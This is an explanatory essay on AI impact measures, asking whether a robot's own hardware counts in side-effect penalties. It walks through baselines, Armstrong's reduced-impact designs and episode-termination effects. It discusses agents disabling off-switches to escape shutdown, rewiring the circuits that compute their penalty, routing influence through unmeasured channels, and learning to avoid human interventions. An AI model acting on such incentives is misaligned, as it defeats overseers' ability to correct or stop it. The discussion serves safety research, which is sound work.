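# Does an AI agent's own hardware count as part of its environment when its impact is measured?

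## What is an impact measure, and where does the agent's hardware enter it?

An impact measure assigns a number to how much an artificial intelligence (AI) agent has changed things. Designers subtract that number from the agent's reward so that the agent does its task with little disturbance to everything else. The agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on and receives observations from. The two are easy to separate in a board game but harder to separate for a robot, because the computer that chooses its actions, the battery that powers the computer and the arm that carries out the actions are all physical objects, like the furniture around it. If the impact measure leaves out this hardware, the agent may be able to wreck it without penalty. Including the hardware may give the agent a reason to protect itself, possibly against the people who want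 to switch it off.

### Why designers penalise side effects in general

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since going around it takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible side effect in advance. Unlisted damage doesn't affect the reward, so a tiny gain in speed can outweigh any amount of it.

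Amodei and colleagues had two reasons for addressing side effects in general rather than task by task. First, a room that people use already reflects their preferences to some extent, so a disturbance is more likely to be bad than good. Second, side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on several impact measures, argued that it is hard to specify exactly what humans want, but that a general heuristic like low impact might be easier to capture.

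The heuristic is crude and can misfire, because an impact measure tracks how large a change is, not how bad it is. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The system has a reason to choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would produce a larger mass of harmless waste.

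Researchers have now measured side effects in real AI systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks. The models caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which a coding agent finishes its task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls.

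### The penalty

Most of the literature on impact measures describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step t the world is in a state sₜ. The agent takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with a probability that depends only on sₜ and aₜ. The agent looks for the way of acting that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward with an impact penalty as

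r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline, the state that the actual state is compared with. The deviation measure d is the formula for how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β is a number the designer picks to set the weight of the penalty.

Weighing reward against penalty lets the agent cause a change that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short cut through the vase is worth 1, the omelette is worth 50, and either breakage carries a penalty of β · d = 10. Walking through the vase scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent goes around it. Breaking the eggs scores 50 − 10 = 40, so the agent makes the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette no matter how much it was worth.

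The agent's behavior depends heavily on the penalty weight β, and the safe range may be narrow. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents in a simulated world of growing and dying cells and penalized them for every cell they changed. With large penalties, the agents became inactive and never completed their goals. A designer might start with a very large β and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a single fixed-size reduction can take the agent directly from idle to unsafe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs.

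### Compared with what?

Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, the world cannot return to its starting state, and the measure may penalize the agent for a change it did not cause. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. It did so under two of the three deviation measures in the experiment, although an equally short route to its goal left the dish alone.

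The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The eaten sushi no longer counts as a deviation, because the customer eats it in that world too. In another example, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. This gives the agent an incentive to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

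*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would now be if the agent had skipped only its last action. One step after the rescue, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so putting it back doesn't reduce the measured impact. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent itself sets a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the two worlds are compared, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to simulate both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare those futures as well.

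Two of these baselines depend on what "doing nothing" means. It is formalized as a special action, the no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. Amodei and colleagues observed that stopping suddenly may be far from passive for a physical machine, such as a robot holding a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where the no-op leads to a crash at almost any moment. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no penalty, because the impact is measured against a crash. Lindner and colleagues therefore ask that a baseline describe behaviour in which the system harms neither its environment nor itself.

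A robot that performs the no-op still takes up floor space, and people walk round it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compared the actual world with one in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from a no-op baseline because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. A no-op baseline thus contains the agent's hardware, idle and normally intact. Whether the penalty registers any difference between that intact hardware and the actual hardware depends on d.

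### Hardware features and external features

We can write the state as a pair, s = (h, e), where h covers the physical things the agent runs on or acts through and e covers everything else. The baseline is then s′ = (h′, e′). If d compares only e with e′, the condition of the hardware has no direct effect on the penalty, but if d also compares h with h′, damage to the hardware can count as impact.

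The standard formalism has a single state s, without this split, and whoever writes the state down decides whether it includes the agent's body. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes one common recipe. The designer chooses feature functions φ₁, …, φ_N, each of which turns a state into a number (such as the air pressure in a city), and d is the distance between the actual list of numbers and the baseline list. The hardware then counts exactly when at least one of the chosen functions varies with h. Amodei and colleagues remark that the choice of features could also determine whether a spinning fan is a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

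Researchers have both included and excluded the agent when measuring impact. The penalty that Wainwright and Eckersley used in training skips any cell that contains the agent. This is sensible because penalizing an agent for changes in its own position would penalize it for moving at all. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which uses the same simulated world, scores side effects only by the disturbance to green cells.

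In the gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, the state includes the agent's position, and in one case this changes the result. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and the simplest of their deviation measures depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. The agent can push the box to the right and later push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box. It can't return to the exact earlier state, so the penalty takes its maximum value of 1, the same as for jamming the box in a corner permanently. If the measure covered only the box, the push to the right would count as reversible.

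Other deviation measures compare what the agent can still do. Relative reachability counts the states it can no longer reach, and attainable utility measures how well it could achieve some goal if it pursued that goal from now on. Under these measures, h can affect the penalty even if nobody lists it as a feature.

### A warehouse robot after its delivery

Suppose a warehouse robot has just put a parcel on a shelf. It has collected its reward for the delivery and has no further orders. Its external features are the shelf, the floor and the charging point. Its hardware features are the arm, the battery and the computer that chooses its actions. All six are in good condition. The arm is empty, so a sudden loss of power would not make it drop anything, and the no-op is as harmless here as it can be.

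The three baselines are different worlds against which to measure this robot's impact. In the starting-state baseline, the parcel is not yet on the shelf and the battery has its initial charge. In the inaction baseline, the parcel is also not on the shelf, and the robot has stood idle since the start. In the stepwise baseline, the parcel is on the shelf and the robot is as it would be if it had idled for only the latest step. The robot's arm, battery and computer work in all three.

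The robot can stop working in several ways. Shutdown means switching it off with its hardware intact, so that someone can restart it. Disabling puts a part out of action, and it may or may not be permanent: a technician can reconnect an arm that the robot has unplugged, whereas a burnt-out computer needs replacing. Self-destruction is the agent's own act of destroying or permanently disabling its hardware, for example by short-circuiting the battery. (The word "disable" also has a nearly opposite use in this literature. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues it names the action by which an agent disables its off-switch and so escapes shutdown.)

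Simple models don't clearly distinguish shutdown from self-destruction. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a terminal state, after which the agent collects no more reward. A robot with a melted computer would end up in the same kind of state, because the model ends there and includes no technician who could switch a shut-down robot back on. To tell the two apart, a model must include hardware features in its state and keep running after the agent has stopped.

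### Why the lowest penalty can belong to an unwanted act

A penalty meant to make an agent careful could give it a reason to wreck itself, because the agent minimises the formula it is given, and the behaviour that does this best may be one the designer didn't anticipate. Amodei and colleagues noted that a penalty on an agent's influence over its surroundings could reward it for smashing a vase, since that removes the option of breaking it later. In Wainwright and Eckersley's simulated world, agents penalised for departures from the starting state would rather destroy "spawners", cells that keep producing new life, than let new patterns appear.

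The task reward normally discourages such solutions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents on a penalty alone, and task success fell to zero in every run because the easiest way to avoid a forbidden move is to make no moves. Their penalty applied to specific bad actions and was not an impact measure, but the warehouse robot is in a similar position once it has delivered its parcel. It has no reward left to earn, so only β · d makes one action score differently from another.

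If d leaves h out, any act that alters only the arm, the battery or the computer gets the same penalty as standing still, so the robot has no reason to prefer self-destruction. Under the stepwise baseline, self-destruction can never do better than standing still, because doing nothing already has zero penalty and d is never negative. Under the other two baselines, it could do better. The parcel on the shelf is a lasting deviation from both, so an idle robot may be penalized for it at every step. If the model stops adding up penalties when the agent stops running, destroying the computer would end them.

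## How did the first proposals treat the AI's own machinery?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed several early impact measures in blog posts from 2012 onwards and in a 2017 paper with Benjamin Levinstein. Each measure compares a world in which the AI runs with one in which it never ran. A running computer differs from an idle one, so the two worlds would differ even if the AI did nothing else. Armstrong removed that difference in some versions by leaving certain variables out of the comparison, and in others by having the designers erase the machine or blow it up before the comparison begins.

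Armstrong had already used explosives for a different purpose in *Utility indifference* (2010), where he imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. He noted that the AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. In the later impact proposals, the bomb goes off on schedule to remove traces, however the AI behaves.

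### A signal that may fail

An AI that estimates its own impact needs to know how probable each future would be if it had never run. That probability is undefined if the AI is certain to run, so Armstrong made the switching-on slightly uncertain. In the version of Armstrong and Levinstein, the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it and the AI stays off. The AI then maximises

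U = u − μR

Here u is the utility of the task, R is the penalty for the difference between the world given X and the world given ¬X, and μ sets the weight of the penalty, as β did earlier. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous success at its task.

For the warehouse robot, ¬X is a morning on which the robot fails to start. Its hardware is present and intact under both X and ¬X, and at first the two worlds differ only in things like the current in its circuits and the contents of its memory. The robot may not stay off for long under ¬X, because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, people would probably just try turning the AI on again. They leave that problem to other methods.

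Even a small difference in the hardware ruins a direct comparison, as Armstrong (2012) explained in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. There, a "master" AI writes the source code of a "disciple" AI, and X decides whether the code passes down a wire or gets erased. One might take every possible world w, specified in full detail, find the difference between its probability with the disciple and its probability without, and add up the differences. But each world either contains the running disciple or does not, so one of the two probabilities is always zero or very close to it. Since the probabilities in each case add up to 1 and the two cases have no worlds in common,

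Σ |P(w|X) − P(w|¬X)| = 1 + 1 = 2

This is the largest value the sum can take, and the AI gets it whether it does nothing or takes over the planet, so the penalty has no influence on which action the AI chooses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, fails for a similar reason. Armstrong and Levinstein note that it is infinite, because X has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other.

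### Leaving out the AI's electricity

Armstrong's first remedy was coarse-graining, which means treating two worlds as the same if they agree on a chosen list of variables. The 2012 post suggests the GDP of every country and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. The 2017 paper adds the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values that these variables take in world w, the penalty becomes

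R = max_w |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

A world with the running AI and a world without it can now have the same V_w, so the two probabilities can be close. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to use millions or even billions of variables, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them.

The remedy fails if one of the variables reveals whether X is true. Armstrong and Levinstein write that the list therefore cannot include the AI's own electricity consumption, but it can include the whole county's if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warehouse robot draws 500 watts. If the only variable is whether the robot used any power today, "yes" has probability 1 given X and 0 given ¬X, so R is 1 whatever the robot does with the power. If the variable is instead the county's consumption, which is about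 500 megawatts and varies by 20 megawatts from day to day, the robot accounts for a millionth of the total, and the distributions given X and ¬X are almost identical.

The same reasoning excludes any variable that shows the machine running, such as the temperature of the robot's processor or the contents of its memory. It doesn't exclude every fact about the hardware. Whether the robot's arm is still attached provides almost no evidence about X, because a robot that never started and one that worked carefully all day would both have their arms. A designer could put the arm on the list, and a robot that tore its arm off would then change V_w. But the examples Armstrong and Levinstein give are all far from the machine, and with a list like theirs a burnt-out robot would be hard to distinguish from a working one.

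Armstrong and Levinstein's second definition of low impact needs a similar exclusion. It uses a large set of utility functions, each a way of scoring how well the world goes, and requires that knowing X makes little expected difference to any of the scores. They have to drop the utility functions that depend directly on X, such as one that counts the hours the robot's processor runs.

### A box with a bomb in it

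Designers can also leave the list of variables alone and prevent the hardware from affecting them. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend doing this by putting the AI in a sealed box, so that people cannot see whether it is running. Any visible impact then comes from what the AI decides to do and not from its mere existence. The box is not meant to contain the AI, since the penalty is supposed to do that.

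*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013) describes an experiment in a box containing a master AI, a switched-off disciple AI, and tools the disciple could use to build a paperclip or to break out and take over the universe. The master has no limbs and can only write the disciple's source code. Thirty minutes into the experiment, a random process X gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. If X = 1, the code goes into the disciple, which starts work, and if X = 0, nothing happens. At sixty minutes, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box. A chaotic cloud of antimatter surrounds the box so that nobody could infer small differences in its contents from the aftermath.

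The penalty compares only a region of space and time that Armstrong called F. He offered several definitions of it. In one, F is everything from two hours after the start, which is an hour after the explosion. In another, F is everything in the universe except the box and its surrounding cloud for as long as the experiment lasts. If w_F is the part of a world that lies in F, then

R(w) = |P(w_F|X=1) − P(w_F|X=0)|

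and the total penalty adds this up over all worlds, with suitable weights. The second definition leaves the hardware out by location. The first leaves it out by date, since by the time F begins there is no hardware left.

Here, the bomb keeps the impact low by destroying the disciple's memory, the worn tools and the finished paperclip, which would all otherwise be evidence that X was 1. The explosion is enormous, but it adds nothing to R because the bomb goes off and leaves wreckage in both worlds.

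Destroying the box keeps R small mainly because the box is also due to be destroyed in the comparison world. If the disciple disarmed the bomb, one world would contain an intact box and the other only debris, so R would be large. The measure therefore gives the master a reason to write a disciple that lets itself be destroyed. A disciple that set the bomb off ten minutes early would add little or nothing to R, because much the same debris would be there by the time F began. An ordinary warehouse robot that nobody plans to blow up, however, has an intact machine in its baseline, so if it burns itself out, the wreck is a detectable difference.

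A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* had noticed this in 2012, writing that an AI trying to minimise its impact might destroy itself, but that people would learn something from the self-destruction, which could change the future of AI development. Armstrong replied with what he called a poor solution. The designers hide the disciple in a box and add a process Y, which has a very low probability of annihilating the box and its contents after an hour. They then make the master indifferent to Y, so that the master calculates that the disciple has little impact as long as it stays in the box. The designers would nearly always keep the hardware, and the possibility of its destruction would serve the same purpose as the bomb in the 2013 design.

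Armstrong expected the master with the bomb to choose among three kinds of disciple. One does nothing, and scores 0 for the task with no penalty. One builds a paperclip or two and little else, which scores close to 1 with a penalty near 0. One takes over the universe to make sure of its paperclip, which scores very slightly higher and should carry a large penalty. The master chooses the second if it cannot predict how the chaos around the box will unfold. If the master is better at prediction than its designers thought, even the second disciple has some foreseeable effect on F, and doing nothing becomes more attractive. Armstrong counted this as a safety feature. A drawback is that the explosion also destroys the paperclip. He left the problem of getting useful work out of the system for later.

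### The overwritten room

By November 2013 Armstrong had dropped the antimatter from his proposal. In *Reduced impact AI* (Armstrong, 2013), a comet is heading for Earth and people ask an AI where to point a laser. The AI works in a private room with plenty of tools. After an hour, the designers thoroughly overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously. This destroys whatever the AI stored in the computer, though the computer itself may survive.

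The test of impact comes fifty years later. S stands for all the information in a thin slice of the universe at that date, including the position and velocity of every particle, with a little noise. The AI estimates what a far more powerful reasoner would conclude from S about whether the AI had ever run. If B is the background knowledge from before the start, the penalty is the expected value of

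P(S|X, B) / P(S|¬X, B)

A ratio near 1 means that S contains almost no evidence either way. The 2017 paper based its measure of impact on how much of the slice the powerful reasoner would have to examine, in random pieces, before the evidence favoured one answer by more than ten to one. Impact is lower when the reasoner has to examine more of the slice.

This version excludes the hardware by destroying it and waiting for its traces to disappear, not by location, since the slice includes the place where the room stood. When a commenter asked about running the test sooner, Armstrong explained that the fifty years were there to make sure no trace of the room's contents remained, and that a highly destructive ending would allow an earlier test.

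Another comment described how an AI could use the long wait to run amok for 49 years, then spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong thought this nearly impossible, because the AI would have to recreate decades of art, engineering and human memories, and catch up with light that had already left the solar system. He accepted a suggestion to test over a longer period as well.

If the AI's answer saves the Earth, S will contain plenty of evidence that the AI ran, so Armstrong exempted the answer. The reasoner is told the message O that came out of the room, and R measures only the evidence that S adds to it. In the ¬X case, random fluctuations in a gas happen to type out the same message. If the warehouse robot had a comparable exemption for its parcel and its memory were wiped after each delivery, it could in principle leave almost no measurable trace of its work.

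One commenter proposed that an AI has low impact if everything outside its box develops as it would have done with the box left unchanged, and if the box itself ends up indistinguishable from its initial state. An AI that wrecked its computer would fail this test, because the computer was working at the start. The commenter pointed out a practical advantage, which is that the test doesn't depend on how the AI came to be running, so it still works if somebody starts the AI by accident or more than once. Armstrong at first thought this added little to the comparison of X with ¬X, though he said he might be wrong. It does add a good deal on the question of hardware, because it is the only design in these discussions that requires the AI to leave its own machinery as it found it.

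### Radiation from the circuitry

A computer in a box gives off heat and radio waves, and people nearby can see its display. Commenters on *The mathematics of reduced impact* argued at length about whether such leaks defeat the approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began with the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow until they change something as large as the weather. He argued that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the accidental effects of its existence.

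Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1, doing nothing is better than accepting an expected penalty above 1, so the designers need only a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty above 1. He suggested measuring only what happens outside the box during the next hour, and sterilising the box before anyone looks inside.

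Yudkowsky replied that a sterilised box would have butterfly effects too, because even the past firing of its transistors has consequences that grow. He also saw that the AI could avoid the penalty by always choosing whatever counts as the null action. It could then pursue its other goals through anything the definition of that action left open, such as the radiation from its circuitry or the timing of the display.

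Christiano answered that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Moving electrons around may well decide whether a hurricane forms, but the AI cannot tell which movement leads to which weather, so its estimated probability of a hurricane stays the same. He compared the hurricane to the combined result of a million events, where flipping any one event flips the result. If even one of the other events is a fair coin toss, the probability of the hurricane is 50% whatever the AI does. Even if the AI is 99% sure of the outcome of each of 1,000 other independent events, flipping one event of its own shifts the probability of the hurricane by only 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion.

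Other effects are predictable. The commenter Wedrifid described an AI that answers a mathematical question and foresees that its answer will lead to a new energy technology. In Yudkowsky's example, an answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI then goes to great lengths to reunite the couple. Christiano pointed out that in his version people read the answer only after the measured hour is over, so its consequences do not enter the penalty. Yudkowsky then asked whether the impact measure was doing anything, or whether the safety came from a short time horizon, a short message and blowing up the computer afterwards. Christiano said that the measure penalised an AI for breaking out of the box within the hour to seize its reward, and that this was just a formal version of "stay in the box".

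Christiano has the better argument about accidental leakage. A measure based on the AI's beliefs leaves out a processor's heat as long as the AI cannot foresee the heat's effects. It also sensibly counts leaks that are predictable. If a robot's motor reliably jams a radio in the next room, the AI's beliefs about the radio depend on whether the motor runs, so the interference counts.

Yudkowsky's objection still applies to whatever the designers have left out of the measure. The AI incurs no penalty for radiation that affects only unmeasured variables or takes effect after the hour. Christiano granted that an AI might send out something that stayed inactive until the hour was over, though he thought this would be hard to do without some predictable effect outside the box. He was also sceptical that anyone could define "the inside of the box" for an AI. The warehouse robot moves among people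 and shelves, so it has no box for its designers to define.

### Finding the right machine

All these designs assume that the AI knows which machine it is. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* worried that it may misidentify itself or X. Armstrong agreed that this was a risk and wrote that the method would fail unless the symbols were "properly grounded", meaning that they referred to the intended things in the physical world. For example, if one of three identical robots in the warehouse attaches the label "the machine that X starts" to its neighbour, it will compare a world in which the neighbour runs with one in which the neighbour stays off. Any variables that the designers meant to leave out of the impact measure for the robot itself may then be left out for the neighbour, so the robot could damage the neighbour without penalty.

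The hardware also calculates the penalty, R. Armstrong and Levinstein note that R comes from the AI's own probability estimates, and ask what would happen if the AI modified the part that produces them. They want that part defined abstractly. A definition like "the output of that box over there" would be dangerous, because someone can physically alter the box. An AI that rewired its own circuits might then lower R without reducing its effect on anything outside. The master AI in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* has no manipulators to do this, but a warehouse robot has an arm it might use.

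## Does self-destruction register when impact means a changed state of the world?

The simplest kind of impact measure counts how many listed features of the world differ from the baseline, so self-destruction that changes nothing else registers only if the list includes the agent's hardware. Even then, self-destruction can bring a smaller total penalty than staying switched on, because the penalty may stop adding up once the agent stops running.

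### Four endings for the warehouse robot

The baseline here is a world in which someone switched the warehouse robot off just after it delivered the parcel, so the parcel is on the shelf in both the baseline and the actual world. The deviation d is the number of features that differ between the two worlds, out of three external ones (shelf, floor, charging point) and three hardware ones (arm, battery, computer). A hardware feature differs only if the part's condition has changed, so a running computer counts the same as an idle one.

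If the robot switches off, the result is the same as the baseline. If it stays on, it uses the charging point, which would otherwise be free. It can destroy itself quietly by draining its battery until the battery can't be recharged, burning out the arm's motor and overheating the computer, all without marking anything around it. A battery fire destroys the same three parts and also burns the shelf and the floor.

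| What the robot does | External differences | Hardware differences | All differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destroys itself quietly | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Starts a battery fire | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If only the external features count, quiet self-destruction and switching off both score 0, and the choice between them could depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the robot's list of actions. If the robot can't switch itself off, perhaps because only a person can press the switch, self-destruction becomes the best option, scoring 0 against 1 for staying on. Staying on scores worse only if the running robot leaves some external trace. A robot that could idle without the charging point would also score 0, at least until its battery ran flat.

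Counting all six features puts the options in a more sensible order. Switching off is best, and if the robot can't switch off, staying on is better than wrecking itself. But the order depends on the weights. If the designer gives each hardware feature a weight of 0.3 and leaves the external ones at 1, quiet self-destruction scores 0.9 and again beats staying on. In this example, each hardware feature needs a weight above one third for staying on to rank higher.

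### Wear, repairs and upgrades

A measure that counts the hardware also counts ordinary changes to it. Every delivery wears the robot's gripper and ages its battery more than staying switched off would. Repairing a cracked arm moves it as far from the baseline as cracking a sound one. Installing a larger battery counts as a change, as does burning out the old one. If a technician would have installed the larger battery anyway, it is part of the baseline and adds no penalty, but a robot that asks for the upgrade incurs one.

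External improvements raise the same problem. Lindner and colleagues describe a system that finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its other work. An impact penalty would discourage this. A designer could penalise only changes for the worse, but would then have to specify which changes are worse. A burnt-out battery is easy to judge, but new control software that makes the robot faster and less predictable is harder.

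Engineers who train robots often penalise particular kinds of damage instead. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot car earns 500 points for escaping a dead end and loses 100 for a collision or 500 for a crash, partly because collisions can damage a real car and its sensors. In *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026), a robot with legs and wheels loses 4 points for a fall and smaller amounts for joint torque and for bending a joint beyond 90% of its range. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) penalises foot accelerations above 30 m/s², and the penalty for a hard landing fades gradually over a short time.

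None of these rules would treat a better battery as damage. But each covers only a danger somebody thought of. A warehouse robot trained with penalties for falls and strained joints could still overheat its computer without a penalty.

### Ten steps of penalty

So far each ending has had a single score, but the penalty formula applies at every time step, and adding up the scores can change how the options rank. Suppose the robot's designer considers the next ten steps, counts all six features and sets the penalty weight β to 1. The penalty for staying on is 1 per step, or 10 in total. The penalty for self-destruction depends on whether scoring continues after the robot is destroyed.

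| What the robot does | Scoring stops one step after the robot does | Scoring runs for all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off | 0 | 0 |
| Stays on | 10 | 10 |
| Destroys itself quietly | 3 | 30 |
| Starts a battery fire | 5 | 50 |

If the scoring stops, quiet self-destruction gets a penalty of 3 and staying on gets 10, so a robot without an off action minimizes its penalty by destroying itself, even though the measure counts its hardware. Self-destruction has the lower penalty whenever more than three steps remain. Even the fire has a lower penalty than staying on, although a real fire could do far more damage than burning a shelf and a floor. If the scoring continues, the wreck adds 3 at every step and staying on adds 1, so staying on has the lower penalty over any number of steps.

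Penalties that come after the robot stops working can still influence its choice. It compares predicted totals before it acts, and those predictions can cover steps after its computer has stopped running. During training, a simulator can calculate the later penalties, so the designer only has to decide to include them.

Another option is to penalize each change once. Wainwright and Eckersley did this when they trained agents in SafeLife, their simulated world of living cells. An agent lost a fixed amount of reward when a cell left its starting value and regained that amount if it restored the cell. Since these losses and gains cancel, the total penalty equals the fixed amount times the number of cells that still differ at the end. For the warehouse robot, a rule like this would give a penalty of 1 for staying on, 3 for quiet self-destruction and 5 for the fire, whether the scoring lasted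 one step or a thousand, so stopping early would no longer help. The drawback is that blocking a charging point for a year would bring no larger a penalty than blocking it for a minute.

The stepwise inaction baseline also avoids penalizing one act repeatedly, which is why *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it. But if the robot can't do nothing, this baseline favours self-destruction. Self-destruction gets a penalty of 3 when it happens and 0 afterwards, because the next baseline starts from a robot that is already broken. Staying on gets a penalty of 1 at every step, because each comparison is with a robot switched off for that step. Over ten steps, the totals are 3 for self-destruction and 10 for staying on, even if the scoring never stops.

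The program must also apply the penalty on the step when the robot breaks, or self-destruction goes unpenalized. The training programs for three simulated robots in *SafeExplorer* (2026) handle that step differently. When a run ends in failure, HalfCheetah, a running robot, gets an explicit penalty of 1. Go1, a four-legged robot, gets a reward of 0. Ant still gets its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus penalties for movement and contact.

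### Ending the episode

Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training agents by reward, divides experience into episodes, which may end because the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The learning program estimates the total reward that will follow each state. By convention, no reward follows a state that ends the episode, so its future value is 0. If every other future has a negative total, ending the episode has the highest value.

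This already causes trouble in imitation learning, in which an agent learns a reward by comparing its behaviour with an expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) discusses a common reward, log D, where D is a number between 0 and 1 that a trained classifier assigns to the agent's action. Log D is never positive, so the agent tends to end the episode as soon as it can. If rewards are always positive, the agent instead puts off finishing its task.

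*DERAIL* (2020) includes a small test for this bias. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or it can enter a third state that ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to stop early does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one. After its delivery, the warehouse robot is much like an agent in the negative version, since it receives a penalty for every step it stays on.

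Ending an episode can change an agent's behaviour even if the ending carries no reward or penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could stop a robot's policy (the rule by which it acts) when it went wrong. In one experiment, the researchers set the added reward to zero throughout and let each intervention end the episode. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the policy being unable to collect its other rewards after the episode ends.

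Their remedy was to treat an intervention as a truncation, which means the recording stops but the program still adds its estimate of the rewards that would have followed. *Light-Loco-Parkour* decides whether to add this estimate separately for each kind of ending. If its walking robot leaves the prepared terrain, the program adds the estimate, because the robot has only run out of ground. A fall counts as a failure, but once the robot has tipped too far, the episode has only a 1% chance of ending at each step, which gives the robot time to recover.

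A designer could treat self-destruction as a truncation as well, so that the estimate for the wrecked robot is a loss of 3 for every remaining step. That estimate is hard to learn, because if every training episode stops at the wreck, the program never observes what follows and may carry over a value it learned from working robots. Keeping the simulation running with a broken robot in it, or setting the value by hand, is safer. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes a version of the second approach, in which the program assigns a deliberately low value to whatever follows termination, regardless of the sign of the ordinary rewards.

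### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general result of this kind. It concerns AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, and some related agents. At each step such an agent receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its predictions of the next percept can have probabilities that add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, by which they mean that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions:

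L = 1 − Σₑ P(e | history, action)

Here e ranges over the possible percepts. If the warehouse robot assigns probability 0.6 to seeing the shelf, 0.3 to seeing the floor, and none to any other percept, then L = 0.1, which means a 10% chance that its hardware fails before it sees anything.

An agent that maximises its expected reward provably treats death exactly like a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is 0. After death the agent receives no more percepts, and so no more rewards, which leaves its expected total the same as if every later reward were 0. The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, even if nobody programmed that value.

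If an agent knows how its environment works, whether it avoids death depends on the sign of its rewards. If rewards are never negative, and at least one available action has a value other than 0, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

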